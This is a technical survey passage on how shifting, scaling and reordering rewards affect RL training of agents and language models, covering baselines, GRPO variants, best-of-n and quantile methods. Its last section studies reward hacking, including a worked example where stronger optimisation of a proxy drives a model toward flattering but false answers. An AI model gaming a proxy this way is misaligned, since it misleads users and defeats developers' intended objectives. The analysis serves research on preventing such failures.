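Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested centring with five common deep-learning algorithms, including PPO and DQN, on 15 robot-control tasks and six Atari games. They note that adding the same constant to every reward would change the problem in a task with episodes. In most of their tasks, a fall or a lost game therefore led to a penalty and a return to a start state, from which the rewards continued.

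All five algorithms performed poorly when the rewards had a common offset or the discount factor was large. Centring with the error-term method significantly improved results on many tasks, did not worsen them on the rest, and made the algorithms insensitive to offsets. It helped less with large discount factors than the smaller experiments had suggested. Final performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centring.

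### Which arm the agent happens to pull

In a policy-gradient method, adding c to every return is the same as lowering a fixed baseline by c. This doesn't change the average update, but it can reverse the direction of individual updates.

Take a *bandit*, a task with a single choice between several "arms", and give its two arms rewards of 1 and 0.5. Let θ be the log odds of choosing the better arm and p its probability. REINFORCE without a baseline changes θ in proportion to r(1 − p) after a pull of the better arm and −rp after a pull of the worse one. Now subtract 1 from both rewards. With p = 0.5, the changes in θ are:

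| | Rewards 1 and 0.5 | Rewards 0 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After pulling the better arm | +0.5 | 0 |
| After pulling the worse arm | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | +0.125 | +0.125 |

Pulling the worse arm makes it more likely to be pulled again when rewards are positive, but less likely with the shifted rewards. This difference is more worrying when a run of bad luck has lowered p, the probability of pulling the better arm, to 0.1. The average change is then +0.045 in both cases, but with positive rewards nine pulls out of ten move the policy toward the worse arm, and only the remaining one moves it toward the better arm.

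*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) calls the first kind of learning *committal* and the second *non-committal*. The paper mainly studies the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the step for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax policy, this means dividing the update by π(a), the probability of the sampled arm, so that arm's parameter changes by α(r − b)/π(a), where α is the step size, r the reward and b the baseline.

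With two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0, this method has a positive probability of pulling the worse arm forever if the baseline is fixed below zero. Each such pull makes the better arm less likely, and its probability shrinks so fast that the agent may never try it again. In 100 runs with a baseline of −1, which is the same as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline, 5%, 14% or 22% ended on the worse arm, depending on the step size. Runs with larger steps settled sooner and failed more often. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 avoids the problem, because pulling either arm then makes the better one more likely.

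Changing the baseline also changes the noise in the updates, which could explain such failures. To rule this out, Chung and colleagues used a bandit whose three arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and calculated the baseline that minimises the variance of the update. Raising that baseline by 0.5 increases the variance as much as lowering it by 0.5. They started the policy with about 88% of its probability on the worst arm and less than 1% on the best, and trained it 15 times with each baseline.

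With the lowered baseline, the policies quickly became deterministic, and some settled on the arm with a reward of 0.7. With the raised baseline, they all reached the best arm, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on the second arm, because that baseline can fall below 0.7, and pulling the arm then makes it more likely to be chosen again. Chung and colleagues prove that in some three-armed bandits, the minimum-variance baseline can fail to reach the best arm while a higher-variance baseline reaches it with certainty. They also found that baselines with equal variance led to different performance in tasks with many states.

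These traps are specific to the natural gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better arm on the two-armed bandit. The committal updates in the table above can slow this convergence, but they don't prevent it.

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, attribute the failures to how aggressively the policy commits to an arm. Without a baseline, a streak of t bad choices leaves the other arms with a probability that shrinks exponentially in t. The sum of those probabilities over time is finite, so the streak can last forever. If the baseline is the expected reward of the current policy, it moves towards the reward of whichever arm the policy favours, so pulling that arm again has little effect. No arm's probability then falls faster than about 1/t. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without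 limit, the agent keeps returning to every arm.

Mei and colleagues prove that with this baseline and a suitable step size, the natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with certainty. The variance of its updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't explain why the baseline helps.

Rewards of exactly zero cause a different problem, because REINFORCE without a baseline learns nothing from them. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions where any bid below 5 loses and an agent that loses every auction has a return of zero. The best bids are just above 5, so an improving agent moves its bids towards 5. If an update moves most of them below 5, nearly all the agent's sampled returns are zero and it has almost nothing to learn from.

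A positive baseline turns those zeros into negative scores, which push the policy away from losing bids as long as it still wins sometimes. In one configuration this greatly reduced the drops in reward. In others the runs collapsed with or without a baseline, and Kumar and colleagues used only three random seeds for each. Once the agent stops winning entirely, a baseline or a constant still produces updates, but in no consistent direction.

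### Rewards of 0 and 1, or −1 and 0

For a maths problem with a checkable answer, giving correct responses a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0 ranks responses exactly as giving them 0 and −1 does. GRPO computes the same advantages from both, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant.

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared rewards of 0 and 1 with rewards of −1 and 0, using an objective that multiplies by the raw reward instead of an advantage. The objective also includes GRPO's clipping and a small KL penalty. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem, with one response per round. With rewards of 0 and 1, a Llama model learned to solve its problem every time after about 200 rounds, and its accuracy on a separate set of competition problems rose from about 2% to 40%. With −1 and 0, the Llama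 and Qwen models failed to learn even the training problem, and their test accuracy kept falling.

This is the reverse of the two-armed bandit, where negative rewards were safer because discouraging the worse arm can only favour the better one. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and discouraging one wrong answer spreads its probability over the others, most of which may also be wrong.

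The raw reward was sometimes harmful even in its 0-and-1 form. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on a problem it solved less than 5% of the time, the model still learned the problem, but its test accuracy then dropped below its starting level. Scoring each response against a group of four prevented the drop in two of five Llama runs and three of five Qwen runs. On easier problems, the group comparison did not improve results and made the learning curves less stable.

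An earlier experiment found that penalties alone can work well. For *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models (4 and 7 billion parameters) on 7,500 maths problems. One version learned only from correct responses, as with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The other learned only from wrong responses, as with 0 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

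Training on wrong responses alone improved the 7-billion-parameter model's score for nearly every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched PPO and GRPO. With the same training, the smaller model scored 94.0% with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Training on correct responses alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score with one attempt, but with more than 8 attempts it scored lower than before training, because its answers had become too similar to one another.

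Zhu and colleagues explain that a penalty moves probability to alternatives in proportion to the probability the model already gives them. This helps when the model's most likely alternatives are good. They also used batches of 8,192 responses, while Hu and colleagues used batches of one, so a single misleading update mattered far less in Zhu's experiment. Because the models, data and batch sizes all differed, the two experiments don't show which of these determined the outcome.

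*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal average gradients can still lead to different training in practice. It examines advantages of the form w(p)(r − b), where r is the reward, b is the baseline, p is the share of attempts that solve a prompt, and w(p) is the weight of that prompt. For a given w, the expected gradient is the same for every b. But with only a few long responses per prompt, the pushes towards successes and away from failures don't balance as they would on average.

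In models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, extra weight on successes made the output less varied, and extra weight on failures made it more random. Decugis and colleagues trace part of this to Adam, the optimiser most developers use, which rescales each parameter's step. When the sum of the advantages in a batch is negative, Adam raises the scores of all the words the model never produces by about the same amount, however unlikely they are. With rewards of −1 and 0 and no baseline, that sum cannot be positive, which may help explain the failure in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

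They recommend starting with balanced weights and giving failures more weight only if the output becomes too uniform. Their 7-billion-parameter model needed more weight on failures than their 32-billion-parameter one. They added this weight by rescaling the negative advantages, because shifting the baseline by a constant affects prompts unevenly. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 above the group's mean. On a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time, a correct response then has an advantage of 1 − 0.95 − 0.1 = −0.05, so training discourages it.

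### A baseline that doesn't follow the group

GRPO's insensitivity to constants means it can reinforce wrong answers when rewards have more than two levels. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.5 or 1 and a wrong one −1 or −2, and all four responses in a group are wrong, with rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1. The mean is −1.75, so the response that earned −1 is 0.75 above the mean, and training reinforces it. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoRPO* that 18% of the responses in an early batch of GRPO training were failures with positive advantages.

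CoRPO stops the baseline from falling below a threshold for correctness, here zero, so the response with a reward of −1 has an advantage of −1. When a group's mean reward is above zero, CoRPO works like GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Unlike in GRPO, adding a constant to every reward can change the advantages. If a designer adds 2 to every reward and leaves the threshold at zero, the threshold no longer prevents incorrect responses from getting a positive advantage.

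Garg and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge which of two solutions was correct. When they trained it on programming, GRPO did better on programming (67.1% against 65.5% on average) and CoRPO did better on maths (61.7% against 60.2%). When they trained it on maths, GRPO led by 1.5 points on maths, but CoRPO led by only 0.2 points on programming. These results suggest that CoRPO generalises modestly better than GRPO from programming to maths, but hardly better from maths to programming.

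### Learning from an older model's responses

Everything so far about equal average gradients assumes that the current policy produced the samples. Developers often reuse responses from an earlier version of the model, because generating new ones is expensive. If μ is the policy that produced the data, the average update is

E_μ[(r − b) ∇ log π] = E_μ[r ∇ log π] − b · E_μ[∇ log π]

The last term is zero only when μ and π are the same. When they differ, adding a constant to every reward changes even the average direction of learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a negative baseline then pulls the policy towards the one that produced the data, while a positive baseline pushes it away.

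Penalties are especially dangerous with a fixed dataset, because training keeps penalizing a response after the model has stopped producing it, and the response's log probability can fall without limit. When Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths with rewards of 1 and −1, plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but later most of its answers were malformed. Their method shrinks the penalty on a response as the current model becomes less likely to produce it.

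With that safeguard, they used the baseline to adjust how much the correct responses counted. If a share p of the data is correct, a baseline b changes their effective share to

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b)]

Setting b to the average reward always gives 50%. Accuracy was highest at about 10 to 20%, whether 10% or 50% of the actual data was correct. For the half-correct dataset, where the average reward is 0, that means setting b between 0.6 and 0.8.

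Another method, AsymRE, moves the baseline the opposite way, to slightly below the group's mean. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, a 2025 paper on GRPO and related methods, shows that this adds a term that makes the model imitate its older responses. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give a reason for wanting this term. They first consider how to keep an update based on old data from moving the optimal policy. One way is to reweight every response by how much more or less likely it has become, but for long responses these weights are too noisy to use.

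The other way is to combine a KL penalty with exactly the right baseline. Under the optimal policy, every response has the same reward after its share of the penalty is subtracted. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with scores of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the penalised rewards are 1 − log(0.73/0.5) and 0 − log(0.27/0.5), both about 0.62. If the baseline is also 0.62, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Using the group's mean penalised reward as the baseline gives this value automatically, and the mean shifts by any constant that the designer adds.

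Lowering the baseline from there makes the learner cautious about responses that the data barely cover, much as a positive shift does in offline Q-learning. Cao and colleagues prove that the data then need to cover only the policy the learner should match, not every policy it might consider. Le Roux and colleagues' method already limits the damage from penalties, so it had less need of that caution and could benefit from a higher baseline.

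## Changing the size of rewards but not their order

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the gaps between rewards. Other changes keep the order of the rewards but alter the gaps, which affects only some training methods.

Suppose a language model gives three responses to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. Both put the responses in the same order, so with unlimited training and no penalty, the language model would end up always giving the top response under either. In practice, training trades off each gain in reward against a KL penalty and performance on other prompts, so the size of the gaps between scores affects what the language model learns.

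### The best policy under a KL penalty

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty appeared earlier without its derivation. It comes from maximising

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all responses y to a prompt. To find the maximum, imagine moving a little probability from response z to response y. The objective changes in proportion to

[ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] − [ r(z) − β log( π(z)/π_ref(z) ) ]

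Under the best policy, no such move helps in either direction, so the quantity in brackets must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use this argument for a wider class of objectives and also prove that the best policy is unique. For the objective above, any other policy falls short by β times its KL divergence from the best one.

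With β = 1, the exponentials of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the top response gets a probability of 7.39/11.11 = 0.67. The exponential of 10 is about 22,000, so under the other reward model the top response gets a probability of more than 0.999.

The reward appears in the formula only as r/β. Multiplying every reward by 10 therefore has the same effect as dividing β by 10, and multiplying both by 10 changes nothing. A value of β that works well with one reward model may be far too small for another that ranks the responses in the same order.

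Adjusting β can't undo every change to the gaps, though. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, raising β to 6.8 brings the top response's probability back to 0.67, but the other two get 0.18 and 0.15 instead of 0.24 and 0.09. The match is only partial because β rescales all the gaps by the same factor, while raising the top score from 2 to 10 left the gap between the lower two unchanged.

The spread of scores can also vary between prompts. If the scores are 0, 1 and 2 on one prompt and 0, 10 and 20 on another, the same β allows a much larger departure from the reference model on the second prompt, as if each prompt had its own β.

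### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* uses a reward model without training the language model. It draws n responses, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive the probability that it returns a given response. If no two responses have the same score, their formula simplifies to

P(y) = ( F(y) + π_ref(y) )ⁿ − F(y)ⁿ

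where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores lower than y. The first term is the probability that no draw beats y, and the second is the probability that every draw is worse than y. With n = 4, the top response has a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80, whether its score is 2 or 10.

| | Bottom response | Middle response | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
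| KL penalty, β = 1, scores 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| KL penalty, β = 1, scores 0, 1, 10 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| KL penalty, β = 6.8, scores 0, 1, 10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-4, either set of scores | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The number of draws does the job of β. With n = 1 the result is the reference model, and as n grows, the top response takes over. Amini and colleagues make the comparison more precise with a lower bound on the objective that best-of-n maximises:

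(n − 1) · E[ log F(y) ] − KL divergence from the reference model

This is ordinary KL-penalised training with log F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores does not change F or, therefore, this objective.

Drawing n responses for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate best-of-n with a single draw. They tested this method, *variational best-of-n*, on a small model that writes movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They measured performance in two ways and plotted each against KL divergence for this method and three others. On both plots, half of the points on the frontier, where no other model did better with less divergence, came from variational best-of-n.

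*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes best-of-n entirely in terms of percentiles when scores vary continuously. If u is the share of the model's responses that score below the returned one, u has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, however the scores are distributed. At n = 64, nearly half of the returned responses come from the top 1%, so the result depends on how well the reward model orders its highest-scoring responses and hardly at all on how it orders the rest.

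Computers store scores with limited precision, which can turn small gaps into ties. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) reports that, on average, only 6 to 40% of the scores in its pools of responses were distinct when stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. A change that preserves the order mathematically can therefore lose it when the scores are rounded. For example, if a developer adds 1,000 to scores of 0, 1 and 2 and stores the results in bfloat16, all three become exactly 1,000, and best-of-n has to choose at random.

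### What GRPO keeps of the gaps

As earlier examples showed, GRPO's advantages stay the same under any positive affine transformation of the rewards. Other monotone transformations do change them. If each of the three responses appears once in the group, the advantages are:

| Scores | Bottom response | Middle response | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 10 | −0.82 | −0.59 | 1.41 |

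The middle response goes from neutral to discouraged, although its score and rank stay the same. The top response's advantage rises only a little, because no advantage in a group of three can exceed √2, or about 1.41. A large gap at the top therefore mostly affects the advantages GRPO assigns to the lower responses.

A method for training models that read images uses this sensitivity deliberately. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, train such models to estimate distances and sizes, with the reward

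2 / (1 + exp(k · e))

where e is the squared error. They raise k from 1 to 100 during training. A smaller error earns a larger reward at every k, so the order of the responses never changes. Consider three responses with errors of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At k = 1 their rewards are 0.995, 0.950 and 0.538, and at k = 100 they are 0.538, 0.0001 and practically 0. GRPO's advantage for the middle response falls from about +0.59 to −0.71, so training encourages a roughly correct answer early on and discourages the same answer later.

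Like Garg and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues object that GRPO discards the absolute level of the rewards. A poor group with rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 gets the same advantages as a good one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their AP-GRPO multiplies each advantage by a power of the response's own reward. If that power is 1, the best response in the poor group has an advantage of 0.04, compared with 1.10 in the good group. They present this as a way to learn from low-reward responses that GRPO wastes, but the multiplication gives those responses less weight, so any benefit for them must come from the smoother reward.

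### Training on ranks alone

Some methods discard the gaps between rewards. Evolution strategies, which improve a solution by testing random variations of it, have long weighted the variations by rank instead of by raw score.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, keeps the rest of GRPO but gives each of the G responses in a group the advantage

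A = 2 − 4 (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. In the three-response example, the advantages are −2, 0 and 2 for both sets of scores.

GOPO uses the order of a reward model's scores because the order is more reliable than the gaps between them. The drawback is that a tiny gap counts as much as a large one. If the scores are 0, 0.01 and 10, GRPO gives the lower two responses nearly the same advantage, about −0.71, while GOPO separates them as widely as it separates the middle response from the top one. If the difference of 0.01 is noise, GOPO trains the model on it. GOPO also needs a rule for ties, or two responses with the same score will get different advantages.

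Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, using groups of eight responses. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's responses over those of the fully trained GRPO model 50 to 53% of the time.

They also compared the two methods after equal numbers of steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO's summaries won 52 to 61% of the comparisons, depending on the step and the sampling temperature. In chat the range was 46 to 59%, so the advantage there was smaller and less consistent.

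Part of the faster learning may come from larger updates. GOPO's advantages have a larger spread than GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the expected squared size of the gradient's random part by

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

which is about 1.7 for groups of eight. Both methods used the same learning rate, and GOPO moved the policy away from the reference model faster. A comparison at equal step sizes would show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the gaps.

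### Splitting a score into thresholds

The order of the scores can be unreliable too, especially when the scores come from a language model that grades responses from 1 to 10. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had such a judge grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times per response. They measured agreement among the 16 rankings on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The median was 0.61, so the judge often ranked the same responses differently. A method that uses only ranks would train the policy on these reversals.

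Their method, ODRPO, replaces each grade with a series of yes-or-no questions: is it at least 1, at least 2, and so on? It computes a separate advantage for each threshold by subtracting the share of the group that passes and dividing by the standard deviation. It then adds up the results. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 involve two thresholds:

| Threshold | Bottom response | Middle response | Top response |
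|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| At least 2 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Sum | −2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |

These sums are GRPO's advantages multiplied by 1.73. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 add eight more thresholds that only the top response passes, and the sums are again proportional to GRPO's advantages. So ODRPO uses the gaps between scores, despite the word "ordinal" in its full name, because a response that passes nine more thresholds than another gets credit for all nine.

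In larger groups ODRPO and GRPO differ, because thresholds can divide the group more or less evenly. Dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided thresholds extra weight. In a group of eight, a threshold that only one response passes gets 1.5 times the weight of one that half the group passes. By itself, this would make a single mistaken high grade more influential than it is in GRPO. Patel and colleagues therefore add weights of

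√k · ( 0.1 + 4μ(1 − μ) )

where k is the threshold and μ is the share of responses that pass it. Apart from the factor √k, the threshold that half the group passes now has about 1.35 times the weight of the lopsided one. The robustness to outliers that Patel and colleagues aim for thus depends on these weights, not just on the thresholds. But √k also makes the method sensitive to constants, since adding 1 to every grade moves each response to higher thresholds with different relative weights.

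They tested two weighted versions on Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. In one set of runs they replaced GRPO, and in another they replaced MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The average score on three benchmarks rose by 1.2% to 3.3% in relative terms. Scores on individual benchmarks didn't always improve. For example, when ODRPO replaced MaxRL on the 7-billion-parameter model, the instruction-following score fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

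ODRPO also made better use of a noisy judge. Taking the most common of 16 grades per response raised MaxRL's chat win rate from 0.53 to 0.55, while ODRPO reached 0.57 with one grade per response.

### Rebuilding the gaps from quantiles

A method can also replace the gaps between the reward model's scores with gaps that depend only on the scores' order. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with its *quantile*, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. In the three-response example, the quantiles are 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for both sets of scores, so with β = 1/3 the top response gets a probability of 0.67 under either set.

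Quantiles also make it easier to train towards the KL-penalised optimum. Taking logarithms of the formula for that optimum gives

β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − β log Z

If Z is known, a developer can fit the left side to the right side by ordinary regression, one response at a time. But Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and rare high scores dominate this average. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Their method, QRPO, instead uses each score's quantile among the reference model's responses as the reward. Quantiles of a continuous score are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so Z is always β(exp(1/β) − 1). QRPO still has to estimate the quantiles, but one to three reference responses per prompt were enough for its best chat results.

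The even spread also gives β the same meaning for every prompt and reward model. The drawback is that QRPO gives an exceptionally good response a quantile near 1 whether it beats the next-best response by a little or a lot.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, which learns only which of two responses is better; REBEL, which learns from the difference between their scores; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. On one chat dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6%, compared with 46.3 to 49.2% for the other methods. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did about as well with QRPO as with SimPO on the same measure, but its unadjusted win rate was 46.6% with QRPO and 49.9% with SimPO. On programming problems, the Llama model passed 32.7% of the tests with QRPO and 30.2% with DPO, the next best method.

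REBEL uses the raw gaps and did worse than QRPO in most of these comparisons. But it also learns from pairs instead of single responses, so the results don't isolate the effect of replacing the gaps.

In theory, when β is small enough, a wide class of increasing functions of the quantile have the same optimal policy. But in preliminary experiments, using the logarithm of the quantile made QRPO slightly worse. Matrenok and colleagues point out that training rarely reaches the optimum, so the choice of function can still affect the final policy.

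### Training goals as changes to the reward

Developers sometimes change a model's training objective without thinking of it as a change to the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* studies one such case. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on solutions it already finds easily, an effect called *sharpening*. The model can then do better on its first attempt but worse over many attempts, as Zhu and colleagues found when they trained only on correct responses. One remedy is to train for Pass@k instead of the average success rate.

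With a KL penalty and rewards of 0 and 1, the paper proves that training for Pass@k has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with every reward on a prompt multiplied by

k (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

where p is the success rate of that optimal policy on the prompt. With k = 4, the multiplier is 0.004 for a prompt with a success rate of 90% and 2.9 for one with a success rate of 10%. A correct answer to the harder prompt therefore counts about 700 times as much. Dividing β by the multiplier gives the same result. Correct answers still rank above wrong ones on every prompt, so only the balance between prompts has changed.

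GRPO would cancel this adjustment because all the rewards in a group share one multiplier. The paper's method, KAPPO, therefore applies the multiplier to GRPO's advantages instead of to the rewards.

For rewards with more than two levels, the corresponding goal is to maximise the expected best score among k attempts. This is equivalent to applying a monotone transformation to the scores that changes the gaps between them by different amounts. With β = 1 and k = 2, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.35 and 1.19, and the top response gets a probability of 0.58 instead of the 0.67 it would get under the original scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 become 0, 0.13 and 2.60, and the top response gets 0.86 instead of more than 0.999. Once the top response is likely, another attempt will probably produce it, so making it more likely adds little.

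The exact transformation depends on all the scores that the optimal policy would earn, which are hard to estimate. KAPPO therefore first converts scores to quantiles, as QRPO does, and then applies the same fixed function to the quantiles for every prompt. This version uses only the order of the scores. It is approximate when scores tie, as they can when the reward is the share of tests a program passes.

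In the experiments, models with 4 and 7 billion parameters trained on one set of maths problems and then attempted the 2026 AIME, a harder competition. Ordinary training (k = 1) improved results most when the models had few attempts, and the improvement shrank with more attempts. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually produced a smaller gain on the first attempt but did better when the models had many attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on programming problems.

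KAPPO also matched a specialised Pass@k method on validation problems. That method needs at least k new responses to each prompt at every update, while KAPPO used one. The researchers based KAPPO's transformation on 30 responses per prompt, which they generated once before training. Generating them took about 5% as long as a single training run.

### Which changes each method ignores

In the table, "yes" means that applying the change to every score doesn't affect the method, as long as different scores stay different. The table omits evolution strategies because their details vary.

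| Method | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number | Any other strictly increasing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | Yes | No, the steps change size | No |
| Optimum under a KL penalty | Yes | Only if β is multiplied too | No |
| Optimum for the best of k attempts under a KL penalty | Yes | Only if β is multiplied too | No |
| MaxRL | No | Yes | No |
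| GRPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| AP-GRPO | No | No | No |
| ODRPO without weights | Yes | Yes, if a final step rescales the advantages | No |
| ODRPO with weights | No | No | No |
| Best-of-n and variational best-of-n | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GOPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| QRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KAPPO with quantiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |

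## Reward hacking when the ranking is unchanged

Some of the methods in the previous section change a reward's numbers without changing which responses score higher. Developers also use such changes to reduce reward hacking, even though the changes don't correct the proxy reward's flaws. Wherever the proxy ranked a worse behaviour above a better one, it still does.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define such flaws precisely. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

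J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If J₁ comes from the proxy and J₂ from the true reward, a learner that moves from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. Raising the proxy reward may then leave the true reward where it was, but it can never lower it.

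### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, while the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot simply picks which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because a choice with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

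The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise does nothing, has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.33. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

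Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when policies can randomise freely. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they have the same policy ordering or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it ranks all policies equally. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.)

The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Every other policy has a position between worst and best on each scale. Cleaning just the kitchen is a third of the way up the true scale and at the bottom of the proxy scale. If a policy's two positions differ, we can mix the best and worst policies, choosing the best with a probability between those positions, such as 1/6. This mixture ranks above the original policy on one scale and below it on the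 other, so the rewards are hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Unhackable rewards must therefore put every policy at the same position on both scales, so they order the policies the same way.

The result also holds for ordinary policies that choose afresh in each state. It still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs with different orderings always exist, as in the example of the robot that couldn't randomise.

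Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It can class a proxy as hackable because of a pair of policies that no learner would come across. It also treats low proxy reward with high true reward the same as the reverse, although a complicated behaviour of the first kind poses little danger. For example, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy is therefore far from certain to cause hacking.

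### The same flaws at different speeds

Two proxies that order policies the same way misrank exactly the same pairs of policies, so neither is safer by this definition. But the definition doesn't cover which policies a learner visits or where it stops, and both can depend on the reward values.

Suppose a reference model gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a good answer 49% of the time and a flattering but false answer 1% of the time. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Multiplying the proxy by a positive number preserves its policy ordering. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the best policies are:

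| Proxy multiplied by | Poor answer | Good answer | Flattering answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | −1.00 |

The proxy has the same error in the last three rows. The error barely matters at a multiplier of 1, because training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, but it determines the outcome at 10. Stopping training early can have a similar effect to using a small multiplier.

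*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where the true reward starts to fall the *hacking threshold*. The paper presents a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. This seems too general. Suppose the true reward alternates between 0 and 1 as the proxy score rises, and each response is far rarer than the one with the next-lower score. Stronger optimisation then favours each response in turn, so the expected true reward rises and falls repeatedly. There is a single peak if the true reward first rises with the proxy score and then falls, as in the table.

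### One reward model under six transformations

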